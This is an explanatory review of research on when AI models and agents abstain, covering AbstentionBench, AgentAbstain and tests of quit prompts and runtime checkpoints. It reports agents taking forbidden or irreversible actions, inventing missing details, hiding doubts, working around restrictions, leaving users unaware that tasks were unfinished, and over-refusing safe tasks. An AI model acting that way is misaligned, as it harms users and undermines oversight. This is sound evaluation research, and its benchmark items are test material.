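Some questions don't justify a definite answer, however much a model knows. A user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details, and others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or have no known answer. A response counts as an abstention if it asks for the missing detail or clearly states uncertainty.

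The study tested 20 models from the period of GPT-4o and o1. No model was best throughout, and increasing Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention. In two models, training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average compared with their base versions, although it improved accuracy on answerable questions. Even on mathematics, which this training emphasises, the models often invented information missing from the question. Their reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but fail to abstain.

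These results fit the scoring argument. One model's developers released a copy from each stage of post-training, and the model abstained less after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards favour definite answers. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model and caused few additional wrong abstentions.

Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* (2026) lists some later results on FreshQA, one of the 20 datasets. A FreshQA question counts as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the model's training data ended.

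| Model | Unanswerable questions on which it abstained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained with TIAR | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 | 20% | 82% |

Among the three large commercial models, the more accurate ones abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern on this dataset with older models. The small Llama model abstained almost as well as the best of the three, which suggests that training a model to abstain can help where making it larger does not. These scores cover only one kind of unanswerable question, and the set of questions is not exactly the same for models with different training dates.

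### Agents that act first and refuse later

Scoring can similarly encourage agents to take risks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that common graders of web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Scoring can also reward doing nothing. On one popular benchmark, an agent that always returned an empty response scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

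*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests both whether agents act when they should abstain and whether they abstain when they should act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes, simulated systems where mistakes do no real harm. In each pair, one task is safe to complete. The other differs by a single change to the instruction, tools or data that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25% on average.

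For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message is a refusal. The agent must get both right. The table shows results for three of the 17 models tested and the average for all 17.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both halves of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
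| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The last column is close to the product of the other two, as expected if success on one half of a pair were independent of success on the other. Being able to do a task therefore did little to help an agent recognise when not to do it.

In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some agents cancelled the flight before finding that there was no suitable alternative, and could then only report that the rebooking had failed. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the forbidden action and also sent a message that amounted to a refusal. In another 17.8%, it took no forbidden action but did not clearly refuse, so the user might not have realised that the task was unfinished.

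Agents often failed because they ignored evidence they already had. When the problem emerged only during the task, they had already received the relevant tool result in 74% of failures. They were no more likely to abstain when the task would change data than when it only asked for a report. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

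The models tested include GPT-5.5 but predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so the best score of 59.5% applies to models from spring 2026. Newer models may do better. Successive Claude and Gemini models became better at abstaining, but successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became worse at it while becoming better at acting.

Liu and colleagues describe a concurrent benchmark by Luo, Wen and Wang that adapts existing shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tasks so that some become impossible. It also measures how quickly agents stop, which matters when each extra step may do damage. AgentAbstain covers more kinds of problem, including high-stakes actions and conflicting evidence. Anthropic (October 2026) found in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had usually worked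 around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Instructions, checkpoints and refusing too much

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as granting access to a smart lock when the user's instructions were ambiguous. A language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permitting the agent to quit raised safety by about 0.17 on average. A longer prompt included an instruction to quit if, for example, the agent could not rule out negative consequences. It raised safety by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks under the longer prompt, and its safety rose from 1.02 to 2.23. The prompt had little effect on most of the Llama models.

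The loss of helpfulness is small in this test but may be larger in ordinary work. Its tasks have vague instructions and simulated conditions designed to provoke failure, so quitting often reduces helpfulness only slightly. It has no matching set of clear, authorised tasks that an over-cautious agent would wrongly abandon.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian included such tasks in their test of the pause that blocks an agent's next action. Of their 144 scenarios, 120 were hazardous and 24 were safe versions in which the user had supplied the missing information or approval. They compared agents with no special instructions, agents with a safety prompt, and agents with a runtime checkpoint. The checkpoint is software between the agent and its tools, so the agent cannot skip it when it calls a tool. It makes three checks before each action:

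1. Every required detail is present.
2. The current state of the system matches what the action assumes.
3. The user has authorised the action, according to a separate language model that reads the conversation but not the agent's reasoning.

Each cell in the table gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of safe tasks completed.

| Model | No special instructions | Safety prompt | Checkpoint |
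|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

With the safety prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer and more useful, so a developer cannot predict a prompt's effect on a model without testing it on that model. The checkpoint gave more consistent results, although Llama completed fewer safe tasks with it.

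Models also refuse too much in chat. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite XSTest, a benchmark on which models refused harmless requests because they resembled dangerous ones. A test should include both kinds of request, since one with only harmless requests can't detect a model that complies when it should refuse, and one with only dangerous requests gives a high score to a model that refuses everything.

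The checkpoint's advantage is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because its designers built the hazardous scenarios around the same three gaps that it checks for. There were only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. Someone also has to specify in advance which details and approvals each tool requires, which is manageable for a payroll system but much harder for an agent with hundreds of tools. A hazard those rules don't cover may pass all three checks.

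### Which of these cases lie outside the training domain

Many of the situations in these benchmarks are familiar enough that out-of-distribution detection would not help. The question about the dog's medicine looks like many ordinary questions, and the training data probably includes many requests with missing details. The question is difficult because it leaves several answers possible, and Rabanser and Papernot list this kind of noise among the reasons for imperfect abstention. A detector of unusual inputs would be unlikely to flag it. Similarly, a question about an obscure person's birthday has a familiar form even if the date never appears in the training text.

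Questions with outdated answers are a form of concept shift, so their wording may resemble the training data. To abstain correctly, the model must account for the date and which facts are likely to have changed.

Tool failures are closer to the problem of the coffee robot and the vase, because an error message is a new kind of input for an agent whose tools all worked during training. Yet agents in AgentAbstain did relatively well with missing or failed tools, passing 61% of those pairs on average. They did worst with conflicting evidence, passing 28%. One likely reason is that an error message makes the problem explicit, while an agent has to compare two records to notice that they conflict.

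Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift among the causes of false answers, along with errors in the training text and problems too hard to compute. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore limited evidence that a model will abstain on inputs unlike its training data. The model may have learned to recognise the usual signs of a missing detail but still answer confidently on unfamiliar inputs. A more direct test would train a model to abstain on some kinds of problem, such as missing details and failed tools, then measure whether it also abstains on a kind left out of training, such as conflicting records.
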